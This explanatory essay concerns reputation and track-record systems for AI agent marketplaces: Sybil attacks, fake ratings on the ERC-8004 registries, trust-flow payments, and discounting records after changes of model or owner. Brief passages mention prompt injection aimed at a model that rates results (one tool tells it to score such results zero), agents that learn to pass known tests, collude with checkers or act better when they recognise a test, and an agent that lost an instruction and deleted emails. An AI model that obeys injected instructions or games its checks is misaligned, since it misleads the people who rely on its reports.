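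John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) concludes that, without a central authority, Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordinated testing. Suppose a marketplace cannot check legal identities, so it makes each new shipper solve a puzzle that keeps an ordinary laptop busy for ten minutes. Someone with a hundred rented computers can open a hundred accounts in ten minutes, and another hundred in the next ten. Harder puzzles would exclude honest shippers with old laptops before they stopped the attacker. Testing everyone at the same moment would prevent the attacker from reusing the computers, but that is impractical in a market people can join at any time. The marketplace could instead let existing members vouch for new ones, but once enough fakes are in, they can vouch for more.

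In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function can withstand Sybil attacks unless it gives everyone the same score. A symmetric function depends only on the pattern of ratings, not on who the raters are.

To prove this, suppose the freight agent has the best score in a market and a dishonest rival has a poor one. The rival creates a fake twin of every participant and has the twins rate one another exactly as the originals did. The market now consists of two identical halves, so a symmetric function must give the freight agent's twin the same score as the freight agent. The rival therefore controls an account that ties for the best score.

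Every way around these results gives up one of the assumptions behind them.

| Way out | Assumption it gives up | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| An authority gives each person or company one identity | No central authority | Everyone must trust the authority and identify themselves to it |
| Trust starts from chosen accounts, or from each customer's own dealings | Symmetry | The chosen accounts gain power, or customers see different scores |
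| Each account or rating costs money | Free identities | Honest users pay too, and a rich attacker can still buy many |
| Someone checks the work itself | Scores depend only on what accounts say about each other | Someone has to pay for the checks and trust the checker |

Giving up symmetry helps because a fake twin has no link to the real market except through its creator. One asymmetric method, called maximum flow, treats trust like water in pipes. If a shipper trusts the freight operator with up to £300, and the operator trusts a fake account with £1 million, only £300 of trust can flow from the shipper to the fake account.

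Maximum flow passes Cheng and Friedman's test because no fake can score higher than the account that created it. But *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attacker can still gain by creating many fakes. If the operator created 100 fakes that each scored £300, a shipper who relied on each score separately could lose £30,000. The paper therefore considers the ratio of the total reputation of all an attacker's accounts to what the attacker earned through real work. It focuses mainly on attacks in which this ratio grows without limit as the attacker adds accounts. If the ratio has a ceiling, an attacker who wants to take more and more from the market must also keep contributing to it.

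### An open registry in practice

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is the largest test so far of ratings without a central authority. It proposes three registries on the Ethereum blockchain, with security that increases with the value at risk. The identity registry gives each agent a number and points to a file describing its services. In the version now in use, the number is a token that the owner can sell along with its ratings. The reputation registry stores customers' feedback. The validation registry is for independent checks, such as having someone else repeat a computation.

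Under the 2025 draft, an agent had to authorize a customer's feedback when it accepted the customer's job. This would have stopped strangers from slandering agents, though an operator could still have had its agent authorize feedback from fake customers. The deployed version has no such requirement. Anyone can rate an agent except its registered owner and operators, and they can get around this restriction by opening another account.

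*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, by Xiong and colleagues, examined every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from the launch of the registries in early 2026 to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
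| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Raters flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings by flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Few of the more than 170,000 registrations led to a usable agent. The study describes the services in the second row as live in one place and declared in another. It counted services listed in the agents' files, so the share that worked may be even lower. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites another study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations and little activity. The count has kept growing, and blockchain-based AI markets had more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026.

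To identify Sybil raters, Xiong and colleagues traced each rater's account back to the account that first funded it and flagged raters that shared a source. A shared source is suggestive but not conclusive, because a currency exchange may pay out to thousands of unrelated customers from one account. The study excluded accounts funded by programs known as smart contracts, but it does not mention excluding exchanges. The test can also miss an attacker who funds each account from a separate source.

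The raters' behavior makes innocent explanations less likely, at least for the largest groups. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 raters with a common source wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 had no further activity.

Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the ratings flagged as fake raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. On Ethereum, flagged ratings affected 81 per cent of the rated agents that offered a service, which are the agents customers are most likely to hire. The share was much lower among other agents.

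Even honest ratings would be hard to use, because the registry does not define what the numbers measure. People have used the same field for quality scores, response times and revenue in dollars. Ratings tagged "review" mix a five-point scale with a hundred-point one, so a 5 could be excellent or terrible.

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and it accepts enormous numbers. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this but not ordinary ballot-stuffing. To raise an average from *m* to a target *t*, an attacker must add

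*n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*)

perfect ratings, where *n* is the number of existing ones. An agent with 2,000 ratings averaging 80 would need 2,000 more to reach 90, which would cost about $5.40 on Base. Most agents have so few ratings that the median agent needs only one.

The sums at stake are also small. On Base, the median agent that had received a traceable payment had taken in $0.70. This is 259 times the cost of a fake rating, but it is unlikely to attract professional thieves. Nobody yet knows how well the registry would resist cheating when agents handle larger sums and the incentive to cheat is stronger.

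Other evidence from Ethereum is mixed. Liu (2026) found in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* that one account had written 65.8 per cent of the feedback for the first 10,000 agents there. But OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that more active agents tended to have better reputations after adjustment. More than half of the ratings on Ethereum came from raters that Xiong and colleagues did not flag, so the ratings may still contain some useful information.

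ERC-8004 warns that a plain average of ratings is open to Sybil attacks. It makes users choose whose ratings to count and expects specialized services to calculate better scores. Those services would need some way to recognize honest raters, but at least 98.7 per cent of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the rater had ever paid the agent or given it a task.

### Ratings that require a payment

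Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a real transaction. The optional payment field in ERC-8004 does not ensure this, because nobody verifies it. On Base, flagged raters wrote 92.6 per cent of the ratings that included a payment proof and the same share of those with no evidence.

Verifying payments behind ratings would help, but it is hard to do. Many agents receive money through x402, a system for paying automatically for web services. Of 669 ratings on Base that included an x402 payment code, 668 could be traced to a payment into the same shared escrow account, which did not reveal which agent had earned the money. These payments seem to have been real, yet most of the ratings with payment proofs came from flagged raters. Some operators may have paid themselves for good reviews, or the funding test may have flagged ordinary customers of a single platform.

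An operator that pays itself for fake jobs loses only the fees that others take. If the freight marketplace charges a 5 per cent commission, a fake £500 job costs the operator £25, so fifty fake reviews cost £1,250. With £10 jobs, fifty reviews cost only £25 in total. The marketplace could give more weight to reviews of larger jobs, but big spenders would then look trustworthy, which is CryptoSlate's warning about treating payment as proof of credibility. Small shippers would also have less influence, and an agent that works for free could never earn a rating.

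### Trust that flows through existing links

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a payment system that limits the damage from fake accounts without trying to identify them. The system uses the maximum-flow idea but closes the gap that Stannat and colleagues pointed out.

Suppose a shipper has dealt successfully with a warehouse and trusts it with up to £500, and the warehouse trusts the freight agent with up to £300. The shipper can then pay the freight agent up to £300, even though they have never met. A payment of £200 reserves £200 of trust on both links, leaving £100 on the warehouse's link to the agent for everyone else who depends on it. If the shipper reports that the job went well, the reserved trust becomes available again, and the shipper gains a direct £200 link to the agent. If the job went badly, the £200 of trust disappears from both links. A thousand fake agents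 behind the freight agent would have to share the same £300.

In simulations with up to 10,000 fake accounts, honest customers never had more at risk than the trust honest accounts had extended to the attacker's side. When scores were a simple count of good ratings, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of fake accounts.

AgentValve is not symmetric because trust starts from a few accounts that the designers assume are honest. A newcomer can pay one of these accounts a non-refundable fee for its first link, much like a newcomer's dues. A payment over a single link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in blockchain fees, and longer routes cost more.

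Refused payments may be a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues built a test network from real Ethereum transfers, with 1,055 agents and 1,628 links. For 44 per cent of the payments they tried, the network did not have enough trust to carry the amount by any route. Even with the loosest route limits they tested, half of the payments failed. In artificial networks with six links per agent, nearly all payments went through, so the system would work much better in a mature market than in a new one.

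The limit on potential loss also applies only at any one moment. If customers don't notice a fraud before the reporting deadline, the system restores the trust and the thief can steal again. A malicious customer can also destroy trust between honest agents by complaining about good work. With routes of up to ten links, each £1 that such customers pay to honest agents can destroy at most £9 of trust. An agent that earns its links honestly can still steal, but only up to the limit on each customer's link.

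### Separate scores for separate jobs

None of these measures helps if the ratings are genuine but concern the wrong kind of work. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes giving each agent a separate record for each type of task and giving more weight to thoroughly checked results.

They imagine a client who needs a security audit of a program that controls $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks, with a 92 per cent success rate in automated tests, and ten security audits that only a scanner has checked. Another has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and human experts judged 85 per cent of those audits successful. A single overall score would favor the first agent, but separate records for each type of task would favor the second because it has shown that it can do security audits.

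Splitting the record leaves less evidence in each part. With only 30 audits, the rival's true success rate could plausibly be from about 68 to 94 per cent, while the range for the first agent's debugging is about 89 to 94 per cent. If the marketplace split the freight agent's 2,000 jobs by type of load, value and route, some records might contain only two or three jobs. It would be better to split jobs only by differences that change the risk, such as whether a load is ordinary or very valuable.

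AgentReputation is a proposal that nobody has yet shown to work. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure how thorough a check is. An agent might also learn to pass a known test without being good at the work, or collude with its checkers. As safeguards, Chishti and colleagues suggest generating new tests and choosing checkers at random.

### Checking the work itself

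The result of an independent check doesn't depend on what customers say, so fake customers can't change it. ERC-8004's validation registry is meant to record such checks, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the three blockchains by mid-May. AgentChain's developers describe a possible use in the *ERC-8004* discussion forum. Their software sends a disputed computation to an automated procedure that determines who is right, then writes the outcome to both the validation and reputation registries.

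This works for computations that someone can repeat. Nobody can repeat a lorry journey, so the freight marketplace would have to check tracking data or ask the recipient. It could save money by checking a random sample. If it checked 5 per cent of the agent's 2,000 jobs, and the agent had lied about a tenth of them, the chance of missing every lie would be about 1 in 38,000. But it would have only a 5 per cent chance of checking any particular job, so it should also check every load valuable enough to be worth stealing.

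AI models can make checks cheaper. One of Cairn's tools asks a small model to rate each result as an agent receives it. A result may contain instructions meant to influence the model's rating. Cairn tells the model to give any such result a zero, but this helps only if the model recognizes the instructions as manipulation.

### What marketplaces for people add

Ratings affect sellers' income on eBay. The postcard dealer got higher prices under his established name, and Cabral and Hortacsu found that a typical seller's weekly sales were growing by about 5 per cent before the first negative rating and shrinking by about 8 per cent afterwards.

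But one company runs eBay, ties ratings to sales, charges sellers fees and can close their accounts, so it is not an open system in Douceur's sense. Its success is good evidence that ratings can work with a central authority behind them, but weak evidence that they would work in a registry anyone can write to.

Even ratings from real customers tend to become less informative, because nearly everyone gets high marks. Zervas, Proserpio and Byers reported in 2015 that almost 95 per cent of Airbnb properties had an average of 4.5 or 5 stars. *Reputation Inflation*, a study of an online labor market by Filippas, Horton and Golden, attributes rising ratings to raters' reluctance to harm the person they are rating. As top marks become normal, a lower mark does more damage, so customers become even more reluctant to give one.

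Agents' scores can bunch together too. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents that had ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. Nearly all of them scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, but their scores ranged from 40 to 100 on Base, and the two sets of scores were unrelated. Flagged raters wrote most of the ratings on both blockchains, so the bunching probably has more to do with automated ratings than with lenient raters.

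Asking raters about specific conduct may produce more useful answers than asking for their general approval. Chard and colleagues had a model rate three comments from each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, using written descriptions of good and bad comments. The ratings barely correlated with the agents' popularity on the site (*r* = 0.02). A second model's ratings largely matched the first's (*r* = 0.85), though both models could be making the same mistakes.

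The freight marketplace has an easier task because it can ask shippers factual questions instead of asking for stars. It could ask whether the lorry arrived within the agreed hour, was large enough and delivered the load undamaged. Shippers are less likely to exaggerate these answers out of kindness, and the marketplace can compare them with the haulier's tracking data and the recipient's signature.

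## Deciding how much of a record survives a change of model, memory or owner

On Monday the freight operator replaces its agent's model. A shipper who looks the agent up on Tuesday finds 2,000 jobs under the old configuration and none under the new one. The shipper could count the old jobs in full, give them partial weight, or ignore them. The right weight depends on how much the agent's behavior has changed. The shipper doesn't know this, and the operator may not either, because the developer controls the model.

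### What developers promise about versions

An operator selects a model by naming it in each request to the developer's servers. Some names always lead to the same weights, while others are pointers that the developer occasionally redirects to a newer model. Careful operators use version pinning, fixing the agent to one dated release so that the model doesn't change without notice.

It can be hard to tell from a model's name whether it is a pointer. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that older names, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, include a release date, and that the same name without the date, claude-sonnet-4-5, points to the most recent dated release. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, names have had no date, but each refers to a single fixed set of weights, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is not a pointer.

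OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to the model behind the name "chat-latest" on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for that model, that snapshots (fixed releases) keep behavior consistent. But the page lists only the undated name, so customers have no dated release to pin. Google emails its customers two weeks before it changes the model behind a "latest" name, and says that its stable models "usually don't change". Shippers who hire the freight agent are not Google's customers, so they would not get the email.

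A model's behavior can change even when its weights don't. Anthropic warns that the software around a model, such as its safety filters and the code that picks each word, can change while the model's name stays the same. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It kept the names and advised customers who use images to rerun their tests. If the freight agent uses one of these models to read photographed delivery notes, it may have become more accurate that day without any change to its page.

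Pinning also lasts only as long as the developer keeps the model running. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialized variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Yet on 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later. Anthropic promises at least 60 days in *Model deprecations* and gave 61 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An operator therefore can't rely on either company to keep the same model running for years.

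Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. This could help after an accident, because Anthropic could run the old model again on the same input. But Anthropic does not promise outsiders access, so a shipper with a complaint would have to ask the company to rerun the model.

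| Practice | What an outsider can check | What the outsider still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed release name | Which weights the developer says it used, if the operator logs the name for each job | Changes to the software around the weights |
| Pointer to the newest model | Sometimes the date of each switch, from the developer's announcements | Which model did a particular job, unless the response named it |
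| Notice of retirement | The date by which the agent must have a new model | Which model the operator will choose, and whether it will test it |
| Retained weights | Nothing without the developer's help | How the old model would handle a disputed job |

### How much behavior shifts between releases

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured the effects of a year's delay and of a change of model. Facchini had language models from five developers play an investor 248,400 times. Each comparison kept the business pitch the same and varied the founder's name and university. Of the models tested in the first round, in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name a year later.

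Its answers had changed, although the prompts were identical. It offered founders from elite universities 0.47 standard deviations more money in 2025 and 0.37 more in 2026. Its preference for French names over white American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. Taken together, the study's nine effects differed between the two years (*p* = 0.005), but no single effect did under the strictest test. A repeat five weeks later found no detectable change, so ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't explain the yearly difference. The cause could be an unannounced swap of the weights or a change in the software around them, since outputs alone can't distinguish the two.

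Facchini also compared four older models with their successors. The pattern of preferences differed in all four pairs, but every model in every run favored elite founders. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and the gap was 33 points for its successor. Among founders who got money, the elite advantage shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000. Three of the four comparisons span a year, so some of the difference may have come from changes other than the new model.

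This is evidence against both ignoring an old record and counting it in full. If the freight agent's old model sometimes misread dates, the new one may well misread them too, but perhaps at a different rate or in a different part of the job.

Several smaller studies found changes within weeks. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment on a dated release of GPT-4o. The framework's measure of how strongly preferences in one setting carried over to another averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in all eight June runs. The paper attributes this to an unannounced model update. A fault in the experiment could also produce exact zeros, though the researchers checked that the procedure and model name were the same.

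*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a pinned model's answers in June and August. One component of its bias halved while a related one stayed the same, and the model began refusing two questions about veterinary cases. The share of repeated questions on which it used extra reasoning rose from 59 to 100 per cent. The paper concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior". A single average score can miss such changes, even when they matter to some customers.

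Facchini reports that from 8 October 2026 Google openly answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. An operator that had chosen Gemini 3.7 Flash by name would have received the new model without doing anything. In the investment test, the preference for elite founders rose from 0.41 standard deviations with the old model in September to 0.61 with the new one in October, and the preference for women rose from 0.25 to 0.47. The swap may not explain all of the difference, since Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders also rose over those five weeks, from 0.71 to 0.88, with no change of name.

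### Whether the named model is the one answering

These comparisons depend on the provider serving the model it names. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for resellers that offer cheap or unrestricted access to models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. They sent each service questions designed to reveal a model's characteristic style, and compared the answers with those of known models. Of 24 model services from three resellers, 11 failed the test and another three deviated substantially. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through Google and about 37 per cent through the resellers.

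The researchers treat a match with another model as evidence of substitution, not proof. Their results also provide little evidence about companies that serve their own models. But a freight operator trying to save money might use a reseller without telling anyone, or without realizing what it is getting.

A provider could make a swap harder to detect by using the cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that needs only the text of the answers. It measures how improbable the answers are under the model the provider claims to use, and allows for legitimate differences in settings. When a cheaper model answered 10 per cent of requests, the test detected the swap at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 cases. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9 per cent of the time.

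To calculate how surprising an answer is, the auditor needs a working copy of the claimed model. The auditor can get one for the models in this experiment, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, because their weights are public, but not for most commercial models. Outsiders are also losing other kinds of evidence. GPT-6 Astra no longer returns the probability of each word, which some audits use, and no longer lets customers control how random its answers are. The latest version of Anthropic's interface has also dropped the randomness setting. As a result, an auditor may be unable to repeat an old test under the same conditions.

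Benchmark scores are a poor way to check which model did a job. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a provider can swap models on a fraction of requests without changing the average score much. A marketplace should therefore treat the model name on each job as the operator's claim unless someone has checked it.

### Discounting the old jobs

The Beta score, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to an agent's record, assumes that the agent's behavior never changes. Hu and colleagues criticize reputation systems for building in this assumption. A simple repair is to multiply the old counts by a weight, *w*, between 0 and 1 whenever the agent changes. With *g* good jobs and *b* bad ones before the change, the estimated success rate is then

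(*wg* + 1) / (*wg* + *wb* + 2).

The freight agent has 1,990 successes and 10 failures. At full weight, its estimated success rate is 99.5 per cent. At a weight of one tenth, the old record counts as 199 successes and one failure, and the estimate is 200/202, or 99.0 per cent. The table gives the results for other weights, with the range that, under the Beta method, has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true failure rate.

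| Weight on the old record | Estimated success rate | Range for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.27% to 0.92% |
| 1/2 | 99.4% | 0.22% to 1.2% |
| 1/10 | 99.0% | 0.12% to 2.7% |
| 1/100 | 95.0% | 0.2% to 17% |
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% to 97.5% |

A weight of one tenth lowers the estimate by only half a percentage point, but makes it about four times as uncertain (measured by the standard deviation). A shipper should want this, since a new model isn't necessarily worse. The estimate falls only because the imaginary failure counts for more when there are fewer real jobs.

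The effect is easier to see for an agent with no failures. If an agent has completed *n* jobs without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. An agent with failure rate *p* completes *n* jobs without failing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 2,000 jobs without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.15 per cent, while 200 support only a claim of below 1.5 per cent. The difference may not matter for a £500 load, but it could decide whether a shipper can get insurance for a £1 million load.

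Frequent changes keep an agent's record small if each one reduces the weight of earlier work. Suppose an agent does 500 jobs a quarter and changes its model every quarter, and each change cuts the weight of all earlier jobs to a tenth of what it was. Just after a change, its whole history counts as about 55 jobs, however many years it has been working. Operators can't avoid model changes entirely, because developers retire models.

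Discounting also gives operators with bad records a reason to make changes. If the freight agent had failed 400 of its 2,000 jobs, it would need about 6,000 clean jobs to lower its estimated failure rate to 5 per cent. After a change of model with a weight of one tenth, it would need only about 620. That is fair if the new model really fixed the problem, but an operator could get the same benefit from a trivial change. A marketplace should therefore give old failures their full weight until the operator shows that the change addressed their cause.

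A fixed weight also reacts slowly to an upgrade that has gone badly wrong. A shipper could instead assume a 90 per cent chance that the new model fails as rarely as the old one, in 0.55 per cent of jobs, and a 10 per cent chance that it fails in 5 per cent. The expected failure rate is then about 1 per cent, the same as with a weight of one tenth. But if two of the first 20 jobs fail, the chance that the upgrade was bad rises to about 80 per cent and the expected failure rate to 4.1 per cent, compared with only 1.8 per cent using the one-tenth weight.

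### Using old jobs to set the weight

One tenth is an arbitrary number. The operator could base the number on evidence instead by rerunning some of the old jobs on the new model, without making any real bookings. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures how much an update changes a model as the probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes for the same request. It estimates this probability on a fixed set of test requests.

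Suppose the freight operator reruns 500 old jobs, and the new model makes a different booking from the old one in 15 of them, or 3 per cent. If identical bookings are equally likely to succeed, the new model's failure rate can't be more than 3 percentage points above the old one's. The operator then checks the 15 changed bookings and finds one mistake. That is a new mistake in 0.2 per cent of the jobs, though chance variation means the true rate could be as high as 1.1 per cent. Adding the old failure rate of 0.5 per cent gives a rough upper limit of 1.6 per cent. A weight of one quarter on the old record gives about the same limit, so this test would justify raising the weight from a tenth to a quarter.

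The comparison needs a baseline, because models don't always give the same answer twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, the same version gave different answers to 2.8 per cent of repeated questions in one case and 7.0 per cent in another. A 3 per cent difference between versions therefore might not reflect any change. The operator should also run the old model twice, which it can do only while the developer still offers it, so it should test during the notice period before retirement. OpenAI and Anthropic both advise customers to try the replacement before they switch.

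*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that nothing reliably identifies in advance the jobs most likely to go wrong, so the operator can't save money by rerunning only those. Checking overall accuracy isn't enough either. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for testing text classifiers, found cases in which a new version was more accurate overall but more often changed its decision when it should have kept it. The operator should therefore rerun a random sample of old jobs, plus every old job of a kind where a failure would be very expensive.

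A track record may need different weights for different kinds of work. In a small manual check of several Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that database and login code stayed stable across versions, while output for tasks that required a strict data format changed more. The freight agent might keep most of its record for choosing hauliers but very little of its record for filling in customs forms.

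Rerunning old jobs can't show how hauliers would have responded to the new version. A different opening message, for example, might have led one to quote a different price. A model may also behave better if it recognizes a test. The new version therefore still needs some real jobs, starting with small ones, before shippers trust it with valuable loads.

### How other fields handle a changed product

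Waymo repeatedly updates the software in its driverless cars but publishes one continuing safety record. Combining miles driven under different releases is reasonable to judge whether Waymo, as an operator, releases safe software. The combined record is weaker evidence about the safety of the latest release, and weaker still about safety in unfamiliar conditions.

Waymo's fleet is also large enough for a new release to build up its own record quickly, an advantage few agents share. The freight agent would take a year to complete another 2,000 jobs.

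The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize changes to an AI medical device in advance. The company that makes the device can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. Changes outside the plan may need a new application.

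A marketplace could borrow this idea. The freight operator might declare that it will move only to newer models from the same developer, rerun 500 old jobs each time, and cancel the upgrade if more than two of the changed bookings are mistakes. The marketplace would let the operator keep an agreed share of its record as long as it followed the plan. This would reward operators for testing and prevent them from choosing a convenient test after seeing the results. But the plan wouldn't cover changes that the model's developer makes without notice, which are less of a problem for medical device companies because they usually control their own software.

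Safety engineering is stricter. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, allows engineers to treat a component as "proven in use" based on its operating history. That history has to be for a specific configuration, and the engineers have to analyse any differences between the old and new conditions of use. By the rule of three, showing that a part fails dangerously less than once in a million hours takes about three million hours without such a failure. An agent that changes its model every few months would almost never qualify, which is a good reason not to use a track record alone to justify giving an agent control of anything that could kill someone.

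### Tying an identifier to a configuration

Discounting a record after a change requires knowing that the change happened. The operator could list the agent's model name, instructions, tools and code version in a file and publish a hash of it next to the agent's identifier, while keeping the file itself private. Zhao and Zhao use a similar list of versions and hashes when they move an agent to a new server, so that the new host can confirm it has received the right files.

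A hash proves that two files are the same, but it doesn't prove that the agent is running either of them. A dishonest operator could publish the hash of its old configuration while running a different one. Attestation addresses this by having a protected part of the processor measure the software as it loads and sign the result with a key the chip's manufacturer put there. A shipper's software can then check the signature and compare the measurement with the published hash.

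For the freight agent, the operator's hardware could attest only to the agent's code and instructions, including the line that requests a particular model. The model's weights run on the developer's computers, so the developer would have to attest to them separately. Until it does, the shipper has only the developer's word about the weights.

Even with perfect attestation, the marketplace must still decide which changes to an agent should affect its record. Hu and colleagues left this granularity problem unsolved. If only a new model reset the record, an operator could completely rewrite the agent's instructions and keep its score. The rules below are one possible compromise.

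| Change | What happens to the old record as a forecast |
|---|---|
| Restart, or move to another server | Full weight |
| Correction of a typing error in the instructions | Full weight, with the change on file |
| Compressed version of the same weights | High weight after a short rerun of old jobs |
| New tool or higher spending limit | Full weight for the old kinds of job, none for the new ones |
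| Rewritten instructions, or a new release from the same developer | Low weight until the operator reruns old jobs |
| A model from another developer | Lowest weight until the operator reruns old jobs |

Only a little evidence supports the order of the rows. In *Alteron*'s pilot, compressing a classifier accounted for one of 16 flagged problems, and the other updates accounted for the rest. That study did not test agents, and a one-word edit to an agent's instructions, such as deleting "not", can matter more than a new model.

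Operators could also make a large change in many small steps, each too minor to affect the record. To prevent this, the marketplace should compare each new configuration with the last fully tested one, not with the one just before it.

### When only the memory changes

Memory needs separate rules because it is supposed to change. The freight agent's record partly reflects what it has learned. Suppose it has noted that one haulier's lorries are smaller than advertised. If someone deletes this note, the agent may start booking lorries that are too small again, even though its model and instructions are unchanged.

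A marketplace could adopt Zhao and Zhao's rule that an agent's memory may grow but nobody may silently reset it. New notes from ordinary jobs wouldn't affect the record, but the marketplace would log any deletion, bulk import or manual edit with its date. It could use a hash of each saved state to detect changes made outside normal jobs, without reading the notes. A wipe shouldn't count as misconduct, because an operator may have a good reason for it, such as removing instructions that an attacker planted.

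The operator can measure how much a wipe matters by rerunning old jobs with the memory empty and again with the memory restored from just before each job. The restored memory has to exclude later notes, because they may include how the job turned out and make the agent look better than it was.

The provider's software can also alter what an agent remembers. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI's agent service began condensing long working texts in the background by default. This kind of condensing may have made Summer Yue's agent lose the instruction to wait before deleting emails. The marketplace should therefore record the memory software and its settings as part of the configuration.

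### When the identity changes hands

If the freight operator sells its agent, the buyer may get the domain, the key, the files and the page with 2,000 jobs. The new owner then controls what the agent does, including whether to keep checking bookings and whether to steal. The agent could still behave exactly as before on the first day after the sale, so a shipper who cares only about the software has no reason to discount the record yet.

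The economist Steven Tadelis studied this kind of sale in *What's in a Name?* (1999). In his model, a firm's only asset is its name, and customers can't see when the name changes owners. He found that people will always trade names, and that no equilibrium exists in which only good firms buy good names. If one did, customers would trust those names so much that bad firms would want to buy them too.

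A thief could outbid an honest buyer for an established name. In the freight example based on the model by Gatta and colleagues, an agent at full volume earns £6,000 per period in fees and could run off with £70,000. With a discount factor of 0.90, those fees are worth £60,000 to an honest owner, while starting under a new name is worth £600, so an honest buyer would pay at most £59,400 for the established name. A thief who planned to take the money and leave for good would pay up to £70,000. If honest buyers were more patient, with a discount factor of 0.95, they would pay up to £118,800 and outbid the thief.

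Banning sales would remove this danger, but it would also remove a useful incentive. An operator that plans to leave the market has little reason to keep behaving well unless it can sell its good name. In *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (2002), Tadelis showed that a market for names can give owners about to retire as much reason to work hard as new owners. He also found that society can be worse off if customers can see the sales, because owners have less reason to protect a name that loses its value when sold.

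The case for disclosure is even stronger for agents, because a buyer can replace everything behind the name within minutes and may be holding customers' money the same day. A marketplace can preserve some of the name's value by splitting the record. Past jobs stay on the agent's page and count fully as evidence about its configuration for as long as attestation shows that the configuration hasn't changed. The operator's record stays with the seller, and the buyer starts a new one. For the first few months after the sale, the marketplace could also limit how much money and how many valuable loads the agent handles at once, which would make the name worth much less to a thief than to an honest buyer.

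These rules work only if the marketplace learns of the sale. An owner can hand over a password privately, or sell the company that holds the account, which leaves even the legal identifier unchanged. The marketplace should ask operators to report changes of control, and should itself watch for signs of them, such as a new bank account. It can also hold the seller liable for the agent's conduct until the seller reports the sale, which gives an honest seller a reason to report it at once.

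## Deciding who bears the consequences of a bad record

Suppose the freight agent's new model misreads a batch of dates and sends fifty lorries on the wrong day. The marketplace adds fifty failures to the agent's page, and shippers start to go elsewhere. The bad record will prevent a repeat only if it harms someone who can change how the agent works. That could be the agent itself, its operator, the model's developer or the marketplace.

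### Whether a penalty changes what the agent does

The best evidence that reputation can change an agent's conduct comes from RepuNet, a reputation system for groups of language-model agents. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 20 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Some had instructions to put the group first, and others to put themselves first.

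The agents played three games. In a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators scored 3 each and two cheaters scored 1 each, while a cheater paired with a cooperator scored 5 and the cooperator scored 0. In an energy-saving program, each agent decided whether to accept some inconvenience for the good of the group. In an investment game, one agent handed money to another, the money doubled, and the recipient could keep to the agreed split or take more.

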